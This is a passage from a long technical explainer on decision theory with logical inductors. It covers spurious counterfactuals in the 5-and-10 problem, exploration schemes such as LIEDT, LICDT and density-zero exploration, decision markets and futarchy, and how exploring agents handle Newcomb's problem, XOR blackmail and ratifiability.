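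The conditional expectation of U given that the agent takes the $10 is (10 × 0.06 + 0 × 0.04) / 0.10 = 6 dollars. To bet that this is too low, a trader buys ten shares of "A = 10 and U = 10" for 60 cents and sells six shares of "A = 10" for 60 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing. Their results are as follows.

| What happens | Received for the ten shares | Owed on the six shares | Net result |
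|---|---|---|---|
| A = 5 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A = 10 and U = 10 | $10 | $6 | +$4 |
| A = 10 and U = 0 | $0 | $6 | −$6 |

The trader has in effect agreed to pay $6 for whatever utility the agent gets from taking the $10. If the agent takes the $5 instead, all the shares are worthless and nobody owes anything. A trader betting that $6 is too high can make the opposite trades, and it also neither gains nor loses if the agent takes the $5.

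### One rich trader

In 2017, Garrabrant used such contracts to construct a logical inductor that misleads its agent in the sequential 5-and-10 problem. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, the agent A_n uses P_n to compare the conditional expectations of the two actions and takes the one with the higher value. One would hope that it takes the $10 once n is large enough. Garrabrant shows that it need not, by modifying the algorithm so that one trader starts with most of the wealth. Each round goes like this:

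1. The rich trader puts all its wealth into conditional contracts. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, and nothing if it takes the $10.
2. The other traders have too little wealth to move the prices much. The conditional expectation stays near 5 for the $5 and near 0 for the $10.
3. The agent takes the $5.
4. The rich trader's bets about the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them.
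5. Its bets about the $10 are cancelled, so it loses nothing on those either.
6. The rich trader still has its wealth and does the same in the next round.

(The construction assumes that the deductive process reveals A_n and U_n before round n + 1. If it is slower, the trader can bet only in rounds that are far enough apart.)

Some poorer trader may well bet, correctly, that the $10 is worth ten dollars. It would make a large profit if the agent took the $10, but the agent never does, so the trader gets its stake back in every round and remains poor. The market therefore loses nothing by its error about the $10, unlike the market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, which kept losing money to anyone who noticed the error.

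The mistake can also barely show in the prices of ordinary shares. Suppose the price of "A = 10" has fallen to 0.1 cents. If "A = 10 and U = 10" costs 0.09 cents, the agent's conditional expectation for taking the $10 is $9, so it takes the $10. If that share costs 0.01 cents, the expectation is $1, so the agent takes the $5. The agent's choice depends on the ratio of the two prices. Both prices must approach zero as long as the agent keeps taking the $5, but this does not determine their ratio.

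The logical induction criterion therefore does not determine what the agent believes about actions it does not take. If the richest trader had instead priced the $10 correctly, the agent would have taken it in every round, and the market would also have satisfied the criterion. The outcome depends on how the construction distributes wealth at the start, which the criterion does not specify.

This is an existence result and does not show that a typical logical inductor would fail. A reader of the post asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is representative of the underlying difficulty. The reply was that one often has to consider the worst case because the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyze precisely, and that it is hard to know whether problems found this way would also arise in real systems.

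The same reader proposed adding traders that bet on every outcome, so that the market always gives each action at least some minimum probability. This would not cost the rich trader anything. Its bets on the $10 are cancelled whenever the agent takes the $5, however probable the market thought it was that the agent would take the $10. To lose money, the trader needs the agent to take the $10 at least occasionally, which is why the post considers exploration as a repair. (Some later proposals instead use bets that are not cancelled.)

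### Problems with and without short proofs

Another reader objected that proof-based agents with a halting oracle can solve the 5-and-10 problem without an explicit chicken rule, and that the difficulty comes from approximating such agents. The objection met with partial agreement in the replies under the post, which also describe a modification of logical inductors that handles the toy case. The modification requires each day's prices to be propositionally consistent, meaning that they fit together as probabilities under "and", "or" and "not", and every sentence already proved to have price 1.

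In the 5-and-10 problem, "A_n = 10 → U_n = 10" has a short proof from the world program. With the modification, its price is exactly 1, so the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 0" is exactly 0, and the rich trader can no longer raise it. As long as "A_n = 10" has a price above zero, however small, the expected value of U_n conditional on A_n = 10 is ten dollars. Provability induction could not ensure this, because it only brings the price of the implication close to 1, and the remaining error can distort the conditional expectation when it is divided by an even smaller price for "A_n = 10".

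According to the replies, however, the 5-and-10 problem only illustrates a broader obstacle, which arises when the agent cannot prove statements of the form A = a → U = u, at least not with the computing power it has, and must generalize from experience instead. Suppose the payoff for the $10 depends on a computation too long to finish before the agent has to act, and that this computation always comes out in the agent's favour. No proof about the payoff is available in time for the modification to use. An agent that had taken the $10 in many earlier rounds could learn the pattern. But if it has always taken the $5, "A_i = 10 → U_i = 0" is true in every past round simply because its premise is false, so the record contains no evidence against the rich trader's bets.

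### A separate market for each action

One could also try to avoid the ratio formula altogether. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent compute a separate set of beliefs for each available action. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor. Benson-Tilsen credits the ideas to Garrabrant, himself and possibly others.)

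In this scheme, a trader receives an action as an additional input, which it can interpret as an action that A_n might take. It may place different orders for different actions. From the orders placed for action a, the agent computes a belief state P_n[a], which assigns probabilities to strings of n bits that encode logical facts. The agent's utility U_n is a function of such a string σ, and the counterfactual expectation of action a is

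E_n[a](U_n) = Σ_σ P_n[a](σ) · U_n(σ).

The agent takes the action for which this number is highest. The formula does not divide by the probability of the action.

A recursive procedure called Counterfactuals computes the belief states for day n.

1. For each earlier day i, it calls itself to recover that day's belief states. From these it works out which action a_i the agent took, and it stores P_i[a_i] in a history.
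2. For each action a that is available now, it collects the traders' orders given a. It combines them with a modified version of TradingFirm, which uses the history and the list of past actions to keep each trader within its budget.
3. It passes each combined strategy to MarketMaker, which computes the belief state P_n[a].
4. It returns one belief state for each action.

Suppose on day 1 the agent computes an expected utility of 5 from P_1[5] and 3 from P_1[10], so it takes the $5. On day 2, the procedure puts P_1[5] into the history and leaves out P_1[10]. It calculates how much money each trader has left by recomputing the orders the trader placed on day 1 when given the $5 as input. The orders the trader placed for the $10 don't affect its budget, however bad they were.

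The procedure scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took. As a result, the sequence P_1[a_1], P_2[a_2], P_3[a_3] and so on is a logical inductor, even with respect to traders who are told the agent's actions. The usual guarantees therefore apply only to the agent's beliefs about the actions it takes.

Benson-Tilsen presents the scheme as a natural baseline and writes that it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". He does not explain why, but the scoring rule suggests a reason. A trader can predict accurately when its input is the $5 and absurdly when its input is the $10, because nothing in the procedure connects the two. Garrabrant's rich trader can therefore again predict a utility of 5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the history contains only accurate predictions and the rich trader keeps its wealth.

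An overestimate would not last. If a rich trader predicted a utility of 20 for taking the $10, the agent would take it and receive 10, and the trader would lose money.

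## Exploration: taking every action now and then, 2017 to 2018

Garrabrant's rich trader keeps the agent away from the $10 by making bets that the market cancels whenever the agent takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* first considers a remedy called ε-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, even when another action looks better. The trader then loses money on its false bets every time the agent takes the $10 while exploring.

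### How a deterministic program explores

These agents have to explore in rounds that no trader can predict. If an agent explored in every hundredth round, a trader could stay out of the market in those rounds and place its misleading bets in all the others. The agents also cannot choose the rounds at random, because they are deterministic programs.

It can do this with a sentence about its own inductor's prices. The exploration sentence S_n satisfies

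S_n ↔ P_n(S_n) < ε,

so it is true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below ε. In each round, the agent looks up the price of S_n and explores if S_n is true. Like the price of χ_n, which approached 80 cents, the price of S_n approaches ε, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of ε it is on. Exploration is then about as hard to predict as a random event with probability ε, although the programs determine it completely.

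The resemblance to a random event is imperfect. In his 2020 talk *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant uses the same method to build programs that go left with a chosen probability. A comment under the transcript explains that the proportion of left turns need not converge to that probability. It only has to come arbitrarily close infinitely often, so the program may go left many times in a row.

A simpler version from the same talk needs no special sentence. The agent takes any action it gives a probability below ε. This is the chicken rule with near-certainty in place of proof, except that the agent actually takes inferior actions instead of only threatening to. One listener found it odd to get accurate beliefs from an edge case that would probably never arise. Garrabrant agreed that this was "pretty awful", but pointed out that the agent will take these actions with probability ε.

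For the proof-based agent, the threat alone is enough to block spurious proofs. Market prices are less strictly constrained, so a conditional expectation can be badly wrong even if the action has positive probability, and it stays wrong until a trader loses money on it.

### LIEDT and LICDT

Soon after the invention of logical induction, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began discussing two such agents, mostly as baselines for something better. LIEDT is an attempt at evidential decision theory using a logical inductor, and LICDT is an attempt at causal decision theory. With m available actions, both agents do the following in round n.

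1. If P_n(S_n) < ε, explore. Among the available actions, take the one with the lowest P_n(A_n = a | S_n), which is the action the agent least expects to take when it explores.
2. Otherwise, calculate an expected utility for each action and take the action with the highest one.

The agents differ only in the expected utility they use in step 2, where E_n is the expectation computed from the day-n prices:

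LIEDT: E_n[U_n | A_n = a]

LICDT: E_n[U_n | A_n = a and S_n].

Step 1 divides exploration evenly among the actions, because if the inductor came to expect one action more than the others during exploration, the agent would take a different one. Each action therefore has a probability of at least about ε/m, so neither formula divides by zero.

LIEDT evaluates an action using every occasion when the agent takes it, while LICDT uses only the occasions when the agent takes it as exploration. The agent's reasons for choosing an action may be connected with the payoff, and exploration is supposed to break this connection. Medical trials assign drugs at random for the same reason, since people who choose a drug may differ from those who do not.

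### What the misleading trader loses

In the sequential 5-and-10 problem with ε = 0.01, the agent explores in about one round in 100, choosing each bill half the time. It therefore takes the $10 in about one round in 200 even while the rich trader is misleading it.

Suppose the rich trader holds the conditional expectation for the $10 at one dollar. If the price of "A = 10" is 0.5 cents, the price of "A = 10 and U = 10" must be 0.05 cents, since 10 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 1. A poorer trader who expects taking the $10 to yield $10 buys ten shares of the second sentence for a total of 0.5 cents and sells one share of the first for 0.5 cents. If the agent takes the $5, nobody owes anything. If it explores and takes the $10, the poorer trader receives $10 and owes $1, gaining $9 from the rich trader.

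The rich trader could reduce this loss by holding the expectation just below $5, which is enough to keep the agent taking the $5. It would still lose slightly more than $5 on each contract it had to pay out. At one contract per round, it would lose over $500 in about 20,000 rounds, and its accurate bets about the $5 would earn nothing to offset this. The traders on the other side would get richer and could place larger bets. The rich trader cannot predict S_n, so it could not withdraw just before the rounds in which it would have to pay.

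Once the rich trader has lost its influence, the agent takes the $10 except when exploration makes it take the $5. It then averages 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 5 = 9.975 dollars per round, compared with 5.025 while the trader was misleading it. Exploration still costs the agent 2.5 cents per round compared with always taking the $10.

### The convergence theorem

The same reasoning covers any problem in which each action has a fixed utility that does not change between rounds. If no two actions have the same utility, then from some round onwards both LIEDT and LICDT take the best action whenever they are not exploring. Here is an outline of the proof, where u(a) is the utility of action a.

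1. For each action a, "A_n = a → U_n = u(a)" is a theorem for every n. By provability induction, its price approaches 1. The price of "A_n = a and U_n ≠ u(a)" therefore approaches zero. Call this price e_n.
2. The probability of a wrong utility given the action is e_n / P_n(A_n = a). Exploration keeps the denominator from falling much below ε/m, so the quotient is at most about e_n × m/ε, which also approaches zero.
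3. Hence E_n[U_n | A_n = a] approaches u(a). The probability of "A_n = a and S_n" also stays near ε/m, so the expectation that LICDT uses approaches u(a) too.
4. Once every expectation is off by less than half the smallest difference between two utilities, the actions are in the right order.

Without exploration, step 2 fails because the denominator can approach zero too. Exploration also removes the need for a short proof about the payoff. Even if the $10 depends on a computation too long to finish before the agent acts, provability induction ensures that the agent eventually assigns the implication an accurate probability, and the agent divides the remaining error by a denominator that does not shrink.

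That number may still be small. With two actions and ε = 0.01, any error in the prices grows by a factor of 200. Pricing "A = 10 and U = 0" at 0.25 cents lowers the expectation for the $10 to $5. *Musings on Exploration*, a critical post from April 2018, cites a theorem with the same factor for another way of estimating the results of long computations. With a smaller ε, the agent loses less in each round but needs more accurate prices to choose well, and the theorem gives no bound on how long it takes to reach that accuracy.

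### Decision markets

Researchers who study prediction markets had reached a similar conclusion several years earlier. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed decision markets, which have one conditional market for each available action. The decision maker takes the action with the best predicted result and cancels the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current market predictions are 60% for developer A and 80% for B, but an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she has not improved the prediction for B. If she instead pushes B's figure below 70%, the manager hires A, and she can expect a reward for correcting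 A's figure.

Chen and colleagues call a decision market strictly proper if an expert gets her highest expected score only by reporting what she believes. They prove that a suitable scoring rule exists if and only if the decision maker gives every action a positive probability, whatever the final predictions are. If some action had probability zero, two experts who disagreed only about that action would expect the same score from any given report, because the action would never be taken. They could not then each do strictly best by reporting their own beliefs.

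If every action has a positive probability, an ordinary scoring rule can be adapted. Let s(a) be an expert's score for her prediction about action a under a rule that rewards honesty in ordinary prediction markets, and let d_a be the probability that the decision maker takes a. The adapted rule pays s(a)/d_a if the decision maker takes a and nothing for the other predictions. The expert's expected payment is

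Σ_a d_a × E[s(a)]/d_a = Σ_a E[s(a)].

The probabilities cancel, so she has no reason to influence the decision. But an action taken with probability 0.5% requires payments 200 times as large, and the market operator's possible loss grows without limit as the probability goes to zero.

The theorem extends a result that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010 about decision makers who always take the action that looks best. They also found that a decision maker can get a single expert to reveal honestly which action is best. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the impossibility result for a single predictor holds for symmetric scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike. *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* suggests making several predictors compete for a fixed total payment, so that they have no reason to prefer one action to another.

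The expert in the hiring example and Garrabrant's rich trader both depend on predictions that nobody will ever check, although the expert profits from misleading the manager and the trader only avoids losing money. Chen and colleagues compensate for rare checks by raising the payments. A logical inductor does not change the payments and instead relies on infinitely many rounds.

### The dispute of 2025

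Even honestly reported conditional probabilities may not be what a decision maker needs. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern with conditional markets. In June 2025, the blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* that these markets estimate the probability of A given B, not what will happen if you do B. For example, people with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also richer and thinner. A market on whether someone dies should therefore have a lower price when conditional on a high vitamin D level, even if the vitamin does nothing.

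A market price conditional on a decision can be a poor guide to the decision's effect. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts the dispute over this and gives Hanson's example of a market on a company's stock price if it fires its chief executive. If the board would fire her only after learning of losses the public does not yet know about, the stock price conditional on firing her will be low, even if firing her would help. *Futarchy Is Parasitic on What It Tries to Govern* describes decision markets as a form of evidential decision theory and traces versions of this point back to 2015.

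In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson answered that people with inside knowledge should be allowed to trade and that the timing of the decision should be announced, so that prices already reflect what the decision-makers know. He added that prices conditional on random decisions would also solve the problem. In 2022, Dynomight had suggested committing to randomization, so the two agree on at least one remedy but differ over how serious the flaw is without it.

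In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a futarchy would otherwise adopt. A commenter asks whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision having been random. LIEDT and LICDT differ on this point. Random decisions ensure that some bets about each option are settled, but if the price also covers ordinary decisions, it still reflects the reasons behind them. The convergence theorem assumes that utility depends only on the action, so the issue does not arise there.

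### Exploring less and less

An agent that explores at a constant rate keeps losing utility to exploration. *Density Zero Exploration*, an August 2017 post that writes up an idea of Garrabrant's, lets the rate shrink to zero, but it must not shrink too fast. An agent that explores with probability 2^(−n) in round n will explore only finitely often, and a trader with enough money can mislead it forever. If the probability is 1/n instead, the expected number of exploratory rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

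But a trader could choose to mislead the agent only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the expected number of explorations is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. The agent would then keep making the wrong choice in those rounds, which could be especially important ones. No exploration rate that tends to zero will work if traders can compute it quickly, because they can look for rounds in which the rate is tiny and bet only in those.

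The post's solution gives a positive weight p(X) to every infinite set X of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to 1. If n is the kth member of X, let X_n be 1/k, and if n is not in X, let X_n be 0. In round n, the agent explores with probability

Σ_X p(X) X_n.

Suppose a trader's list of rounds is the powers of 2, and the list has a weight of 1/4. Round 1,024 is tenth on the list, so the agent explores in that round with probability at least 1/40, instead of 1/1,024. The expected number of explorations over the whole list is at least 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which is again infinite. The overall rate still tends to zero, because X_n tends to zero for every X and the weights have a finite sum. The rate can be computed, but not quickly enough for traders to exploit it.

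*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration*, from March 2018, points out a gap in the obvious proof that this exploration happens. The agent explores when a sentence is true, so the proof has to show that the sentence is true infinitely often. If it were true only finitely often, a trader could sell it at about $1/n in every round n and earn an unlimited amount. But if the result of round n becomes known only in round 2n, the trader has by then sold n more shares that are still unsettled, each of which could cost it $1. Its possible losses have no limit, so this strategy does not count as exploitation. If the trader instead waits for each result before selling again, it sells only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and earns no more than $2 in total.

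An update to the post largely withdraws the objection. If traders can efficiently compute a limit on how long results take, they can pick a set of rounds spaced far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next sale. The weighted scheme gives this set its own rate of at least p(X)/k. In the example, a trader that sells only at powers of 2 never has more than one unsettled share. It can charge about p(X), p(X)/2, p(X)/3 and so on, so its earnings have no upper limit.

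### Actions that cannot be undone

Exploration is much more dangerous if a single action can have permanent consequences. *Musings on Exploration* lists some actions that an agent should not explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. A trap is an action whose bad result cannot be undone. If an agent takes such an action with probability 0.005 per round, independently each time, the chance that it avoids the action for 1,000 rounds is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. Vanishing exploration only delays the action, because the exploration rates must still have an infinite sum for misleading traders to go broke, and this makes the agent certain to take the action eventually.

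The convergence theorem does not conflict with this, because it describes a world without traps. Each round has its own utility U_n, which earlier actions do not affect. *Musings on Exploration* argues that this makes the setting unsuitable for studying when exploration is worth the risk. A reply under the post counters that an agent learns mostly from the exploration of similar but simpler agents, so only a few of them suffer disasters. This helps if the simpler agents are simulations whose disasters stay inside the simulation, but the standard agents still explore just as much.

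The post also predicts that an agent would delete its exploration step once it could edit its own code. The post's preferred model is AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth more than the risk. Adding random exploration would make AIXI worse off by its own probabilities. Others replied that an agent might keep the step if it recognized that it needed exploration to evaluate the other actions.

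AIXI also has the original problem. The post cites a result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter in which AIXI's initial beliefs give a high probability to a world where any departure from a certain sequence of actions leads to hell. AIXI then follows that sequence forever and never tests the belief, just as an agent that believes the $10 is worthless never takes it and finds out otherwise.

For agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, the dilemma seems unavoidable. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* reports a theorem, proved with Hutter, that exploring enough to guarantee strong performance in the limit is also enough to kill the agent if the environment is minimally difficult and dangerous. The author advises leaving exploration to a person or some other trusted entity. *Musings on Exploration* likewise favours agents that ask a human when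 they suspect a trap. Both proposals get information about the untaken action from someone who already knows something about it, but the agent in the 5-and-10 problem has no such source.

### When a random action differs from a chosen one

Even harmless exploration can mislead the agent, because an action may have different results when taken at random than when chosen. *Two Major Obstacles* mentions running time as a trivial difference, since an exploring agent can skip comparing the actions. Suppose action b pays $8 if the agent acts at once and $4 if it compares the options first, while action a pays $6 either way. LICDT judges actions only by their results during exploration, where b pays more, so it chooses b in almost every round and gets $4.

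LIEDT does better here. If it always chose a, it would take b only when exploring, and its conditional expectation for b would be $8. But if it switched to b, it would mostly be taking b deliberately, and the expectation would fall towards $4. The only stable outcome is to choose b deliberately about as often as it explores into b, which keeps the expectation near $6. With ε = 0.01, it still takes a in about 99% of rounds.

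Running time rarely matters this much. Garrabrant is more concerned that exploration can change how predictable an action is. An agent that takes the same action in nearly every round is easy to predict, but a predictor with the same information as the agent cannot foresee when the agent will explore. In a Newcomblike problem, the agent may therefore learn from exploration what happens when it surprises the predictor, and apply this to choices the predictor expects.

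## Exploration when the environment predicts the agent, 2017

In 2017, Abram Demski, later a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, worked out what LIEDT and LICDT would learn from exploration in two problems where the environment predicts the agent. LIEDT judges an action by every occasion when the agent takes it, and LICDT only by the exploratory ones. In Demski's analysis, they mostly agree about Newcomb's problem, although EDT and CDT disagree about it, and their choice depends on whether the predictor can foresee exploration.

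### A predictor that shares the agent's inductor

Let A_n = 1 mean that the agent takes one box and A_n = 2 that it takes both. The indicator I(A_n = 1) equals 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 otherwise. Demski's version of the problem has the utility

U_n = 10·P_n(A_n = 1) − I(A_n = 1).

The predictor consults the same inductor as the agent, so it can predict the agent exactly as well as the agent can predict itself. It puts a prize worth 10 in the opaque box with probability P_n(A_n = 1). An agent that takes only this box gives up the transparent one, which is worth 1.

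The agent would do best by taking both boxes when the predictor expected it to take one, but it can't rely on this because the inductor would learn to predict it. As long as p matches how often the agent takes one box, its average utility is 9p, where p is P_n(A_n = 1). An agent that explores in 1% of rounds, split evenly between the two actions, averages 9 × 0.995 = 8.955 if it takes one box in all other rounds and 9 × 0.005 = 0.045 if it takes both.

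Demski proves that LIEDT comes to take both boxes:

1. The inductor itself posts the price p, and its beliefs about its own prices become accurate. It is therefore almost certain of p.
2. Because exploration keeps the probability of each action away from zero, the inductor still expects the prediction to be p after conditioning on either action.
3. For large n, E_n[U_n | A_n = 1] is therefore close to 10p − 1, and E_n[U_n | A_n = 2] is close to 10p.
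4. Taking both boxes looks better by 1, whatever p is. The agent takes both whenever it is not exploring, and p falls to about 0.005.

(Demski's written proof leaves out the factor of 10 in step 3, but the difference is still 1.)

CDT agents use this argument in Newcomb's problem, with p as the probability that the box is full. LICDT reaches the same conclusion because p does not depend on whether the agent explores.

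Whenever the agent takes one box while exploring, the predictor expected it to take both, so the agent gets 0.05 − 1 = −0.95 instead of 0.05. These observations are accurate, but they only show what happens when an agent takes one box unexpectedly. An agent gets close to 9 only if it takes one box predictably, and exploration can never provide an example of that because nothing with the inductor's power can foresee exploration. Even if the agent had once taken one box regularly and the inductor had learned that utility rises with p, the agent would not use this knowledge, because it compares the two actions at the current value of p.

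*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* makes the same point with the two bills. The utility is now

U_n = (A_n + 100·P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000,

so the agent gets the bill it takes plus up to $100 if the inductor expects it to take the $5, all divided by 1,000 to keep utility small. Leaving exploration aside, an agent that always takes the $5 gets $105 per round, and one that always takes the $10 gets $10. The exploring agent learns that the $10 is worth five dollars more at any given prediction, and it settles on the $10. Exploration was supposed to stop the agent from taking the $5, but here it costs the agent about $95 a round.

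### A predictor that foresees exploration

Now suppose that the predictor knows which action the agent will take, including when it explores. The prediction then equals I(A_n = 1), and the utility becomes

U_n = 10·I(A_n = 1) − I(A_n = 1) = 9·I(A_n = 1).

Taking one box yields 9 and taking both yields 0. Since the utility depends only on the action, the convergence theorem for exploring agents applies, and both LIEDT and LICDT come to take one box. LICDT does so even though it was meant to imitate CDT, because whenever it explores by taking one box, it finds that box full.

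A mixture of the two cases shows how much foresight is enough. Suppose that the predictor learns the agent's actual action in a fraction q of rounds, which the agent cannot identify, and relies on p in the others. The expected utilities are

one box: 10(q + (1 − q)p) − 1,

two boxes: 10(1 − q)p.

The difference is 10q − 1, so both agents take one box if q is above 0.1.

The predictor's overall accuracy matters much less than its accuracy when the agent explores. If an agent takes both boxes in 99.5% of rounds, a predictor that always guesses that it will take both is right 99.5% of the time. In the standard example, EDT takes one box against a predictor that is right only 99% of the time. But if all the errors occur when the agent explores, LIEDT never observes a correct prediction that it will take one box.

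### An opponent that imitates the agent

The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

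Garrabrant considers an LIEDT agent whose opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. If the opponent cooperates with the probability p that the inductor gives to the agent's cooperation, the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting. It therefore expects more from defecting, even though a good imitator will usually make the same choice as the agent.

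If the agent starts out cooperating, p is near 1. The opponent does not predict the agent's exploratory defections, so they earn nearly 3, compared with nearly 2 for cooperating, and the agent learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection, and the agent's payoff falls to about 1. The agent can observe this decline, but it regards the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own current action, so it keeps defecting.

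### XOR blackmail

Demski's other problem is a standard case in which CDT seems to give better advice than EDT. A disaster D_n happens with probability 0.01, and the agent cannot predict it. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and the agent. He sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has happened, or the agent would pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is the logical operation "one or the other, but not both".) The disaster costs 2 and paying costs 1. With A_n = 1 now meaning that the agent pays,

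U_n = −I(A_n = 1) − 2·I(D_n).

The four cases are as follows.

| | The agent would pay | The agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | No letter, utility −2 | Letter, utility −2 |
| No disaster | Letter, utility −1 | No letter, utility 0 |

An agent that always pays has an average utility of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2) = −1.01 per round. An agent that always refuses averages 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02. But an agent that has received the letter and does not yet know what it will do can reason that if it pays, there has been no disaster. EDT therefore recommends paying. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment cannot affect the disaster.

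Demski proves that LICDT learns to pay whenever it receives a letter and is not exploring. Both LICDT and LIEDT add their observations to the inductor's information, so they compare paying and refusing given that the letter has arrived. If LICDT receives a letter and explores by paying, there has been no disaster, and it gets −1. If it receives a letter and explores by refusing, there has been a disaster, and it gets −2. LICDT pays because the inductor learns both payoffs.

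The blackmailer chooses the rounds in which exploration takes place, which undermines exploration as a randomized trial. Similarly, a doctor who knows in advance which places in a drug trial will get the drug could fill those places with healthy people and the placebo places with sick people. The drug would then appear to work even if it had no effect, although the assignment was random.

The agent's belief about refusing, unlike a spurious counterfactual, is accurate each time the agent tests it. After a letter, refusing coincides with a disaster, so no trader can make money by betting otherwise. The agent errs by considering only rounds in which it has a letter and ignoring how its readiness to pay affects the number of letters it receives.

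If the blackmailer cannot foresee exploration, the letter tells the agent nothing about which action it will explore. Let d be the probability of a disaster given the letter. The agent then expects −2d − 1 from paying and −2d from refusing, so it refuses. The two problems therefore follow the same pattern, with both agents making the same choices:

| | The predictor cannot foresee exploration | The predictor foresees exploration |
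|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse to pay | Pay |

Demski's two proofs cover LIEDT in the upper left of this table and LICDT in the lower right. The result in the upper right follows from the convergence theorem. He states the general pattern without proving it.

### Two ways to refuse

Demski later found that the agents can also refuse a perfect blackmailer, but for a reason he calls "bonkers". This happens if the agent explores by taking any action to which it assigns a probability below ε and the disaster is rare enough, for example if ε is 1% and the disaster happens once in 100,000 rounds.

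1. Suppose that the agent pays in at least 1% of all rounds, or 1,000 in every 100,000.
2. Letters that it refuses arrive only when there is a disaster, so there is at most about one of them in 100,000 rounds. The agent therefore pays in response to at least 99.9% of its letters.
3. The inductor learns this pattern. When a letter arrives, it gives paying a probability above 99%.
4. Refusing now has a probability below 1%, so the exploration rule makes the agent refuse.
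5. The blackmailer foresees the refusal and sends a letter only if there is a disaster. The agent then almost never pays, which contradicts step 1.

The agent therefore pays in fewer than 1% of rounds. In most rounds, the blackmailer simulates the agent, finds that it would refuse, and sends nothing. This is the outcome we wanted, but the agent refuses because it is very confident that it will pay.

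The same rule can make the agent miss a prize. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take just that box after seeing it full. The agent therefore sees the large box full only in rounds when it will take one box. If this happened infinitely often, its probability of taking one box after seeing the large box full would approach 1. The exploration rule would then make it take both, and the predictor would foresee this and leave the large box empty. So from some round onwards, the agent always sees the large box empty. Demski thinks that other exploration rules do only slightly better against perfect predictors.

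The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a better reason to refuse in the discussion under *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). Her agent learns incomplete models, which predict only some features of the environment. It looks for a policy whose average payoff a model can guarantee, however the features it doesn't predict turn out.

One such model predicts disasters in 1% of rounds whatever the agent does, and predicts nothing about letters. If each disaster reduces the agent's utility by 2, this model guarantees an average of −0.02 to an agent that refuses. In another model, paying prevents the disaster. This model fits everything the agent observes, but it guarantees only −2, because the agent cannot pay if no letter arrives. An agent that pursues the best guarantee will therefore act on the first model and refuse. Kosoy sketched this argument in a comment, without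 a full proof. Unlike LICDT, her agent evaluates its policy over all rounds, including those without a letter.

### Ratifiable choices

Demski explains the results for weaker predictors with an idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that is confident of making it. In the equal-power version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that is confident of taking one box has p = 0.995. It expects 8.95 from one box and 9.95 from two, so it would rather take both. An agent that is confident of taking both has p = 0.005 and expects −0.95 from one box and 0.05 from two. Taking both is therefore the only ratifiable choice.

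Jeffrey proposed this condition to make EDT agree with CDT in cases where they seemed to conflict. Ordinary EDT takes one box because the agent's action is evidence about the prediction. If the agent already knows its policy, it also knows what an equally informed predictor expects, and the action provides no further evidence. A logical inductor learns its agent's policy, so LIEDT meets Jeffrey's condition automatically.

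The same self-knowledge helps in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose the lesion influences smoking only through the agent's decision. An agent that already knows what it will decide learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so even EDT permits it to smoke.

Demski also questions whether the usual comparisons of EDT and CDT give both theories the same problem. Newcomb's predictor predicts from facts about the agent, such as its code. If the agent knows these facts too, it isn't obvious that conditioning on an action should change its belief about the prediction. The supposed correlation comes from the agent's uncertainty about what its own code implies. An argument that EDT takes one box therefore relies on an assumption about how the agent handles logical uncertainty, and logical inductors do not satisfy that assumption.

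Four years later, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary learning algorithms in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their agents estimate the future reward from each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. The environment can respond directly to an agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. They proved that if the estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate with probability approaching 1, then the agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. Only taking both is ratifiable, so these agents cannot converge to the better policy of taking one box.

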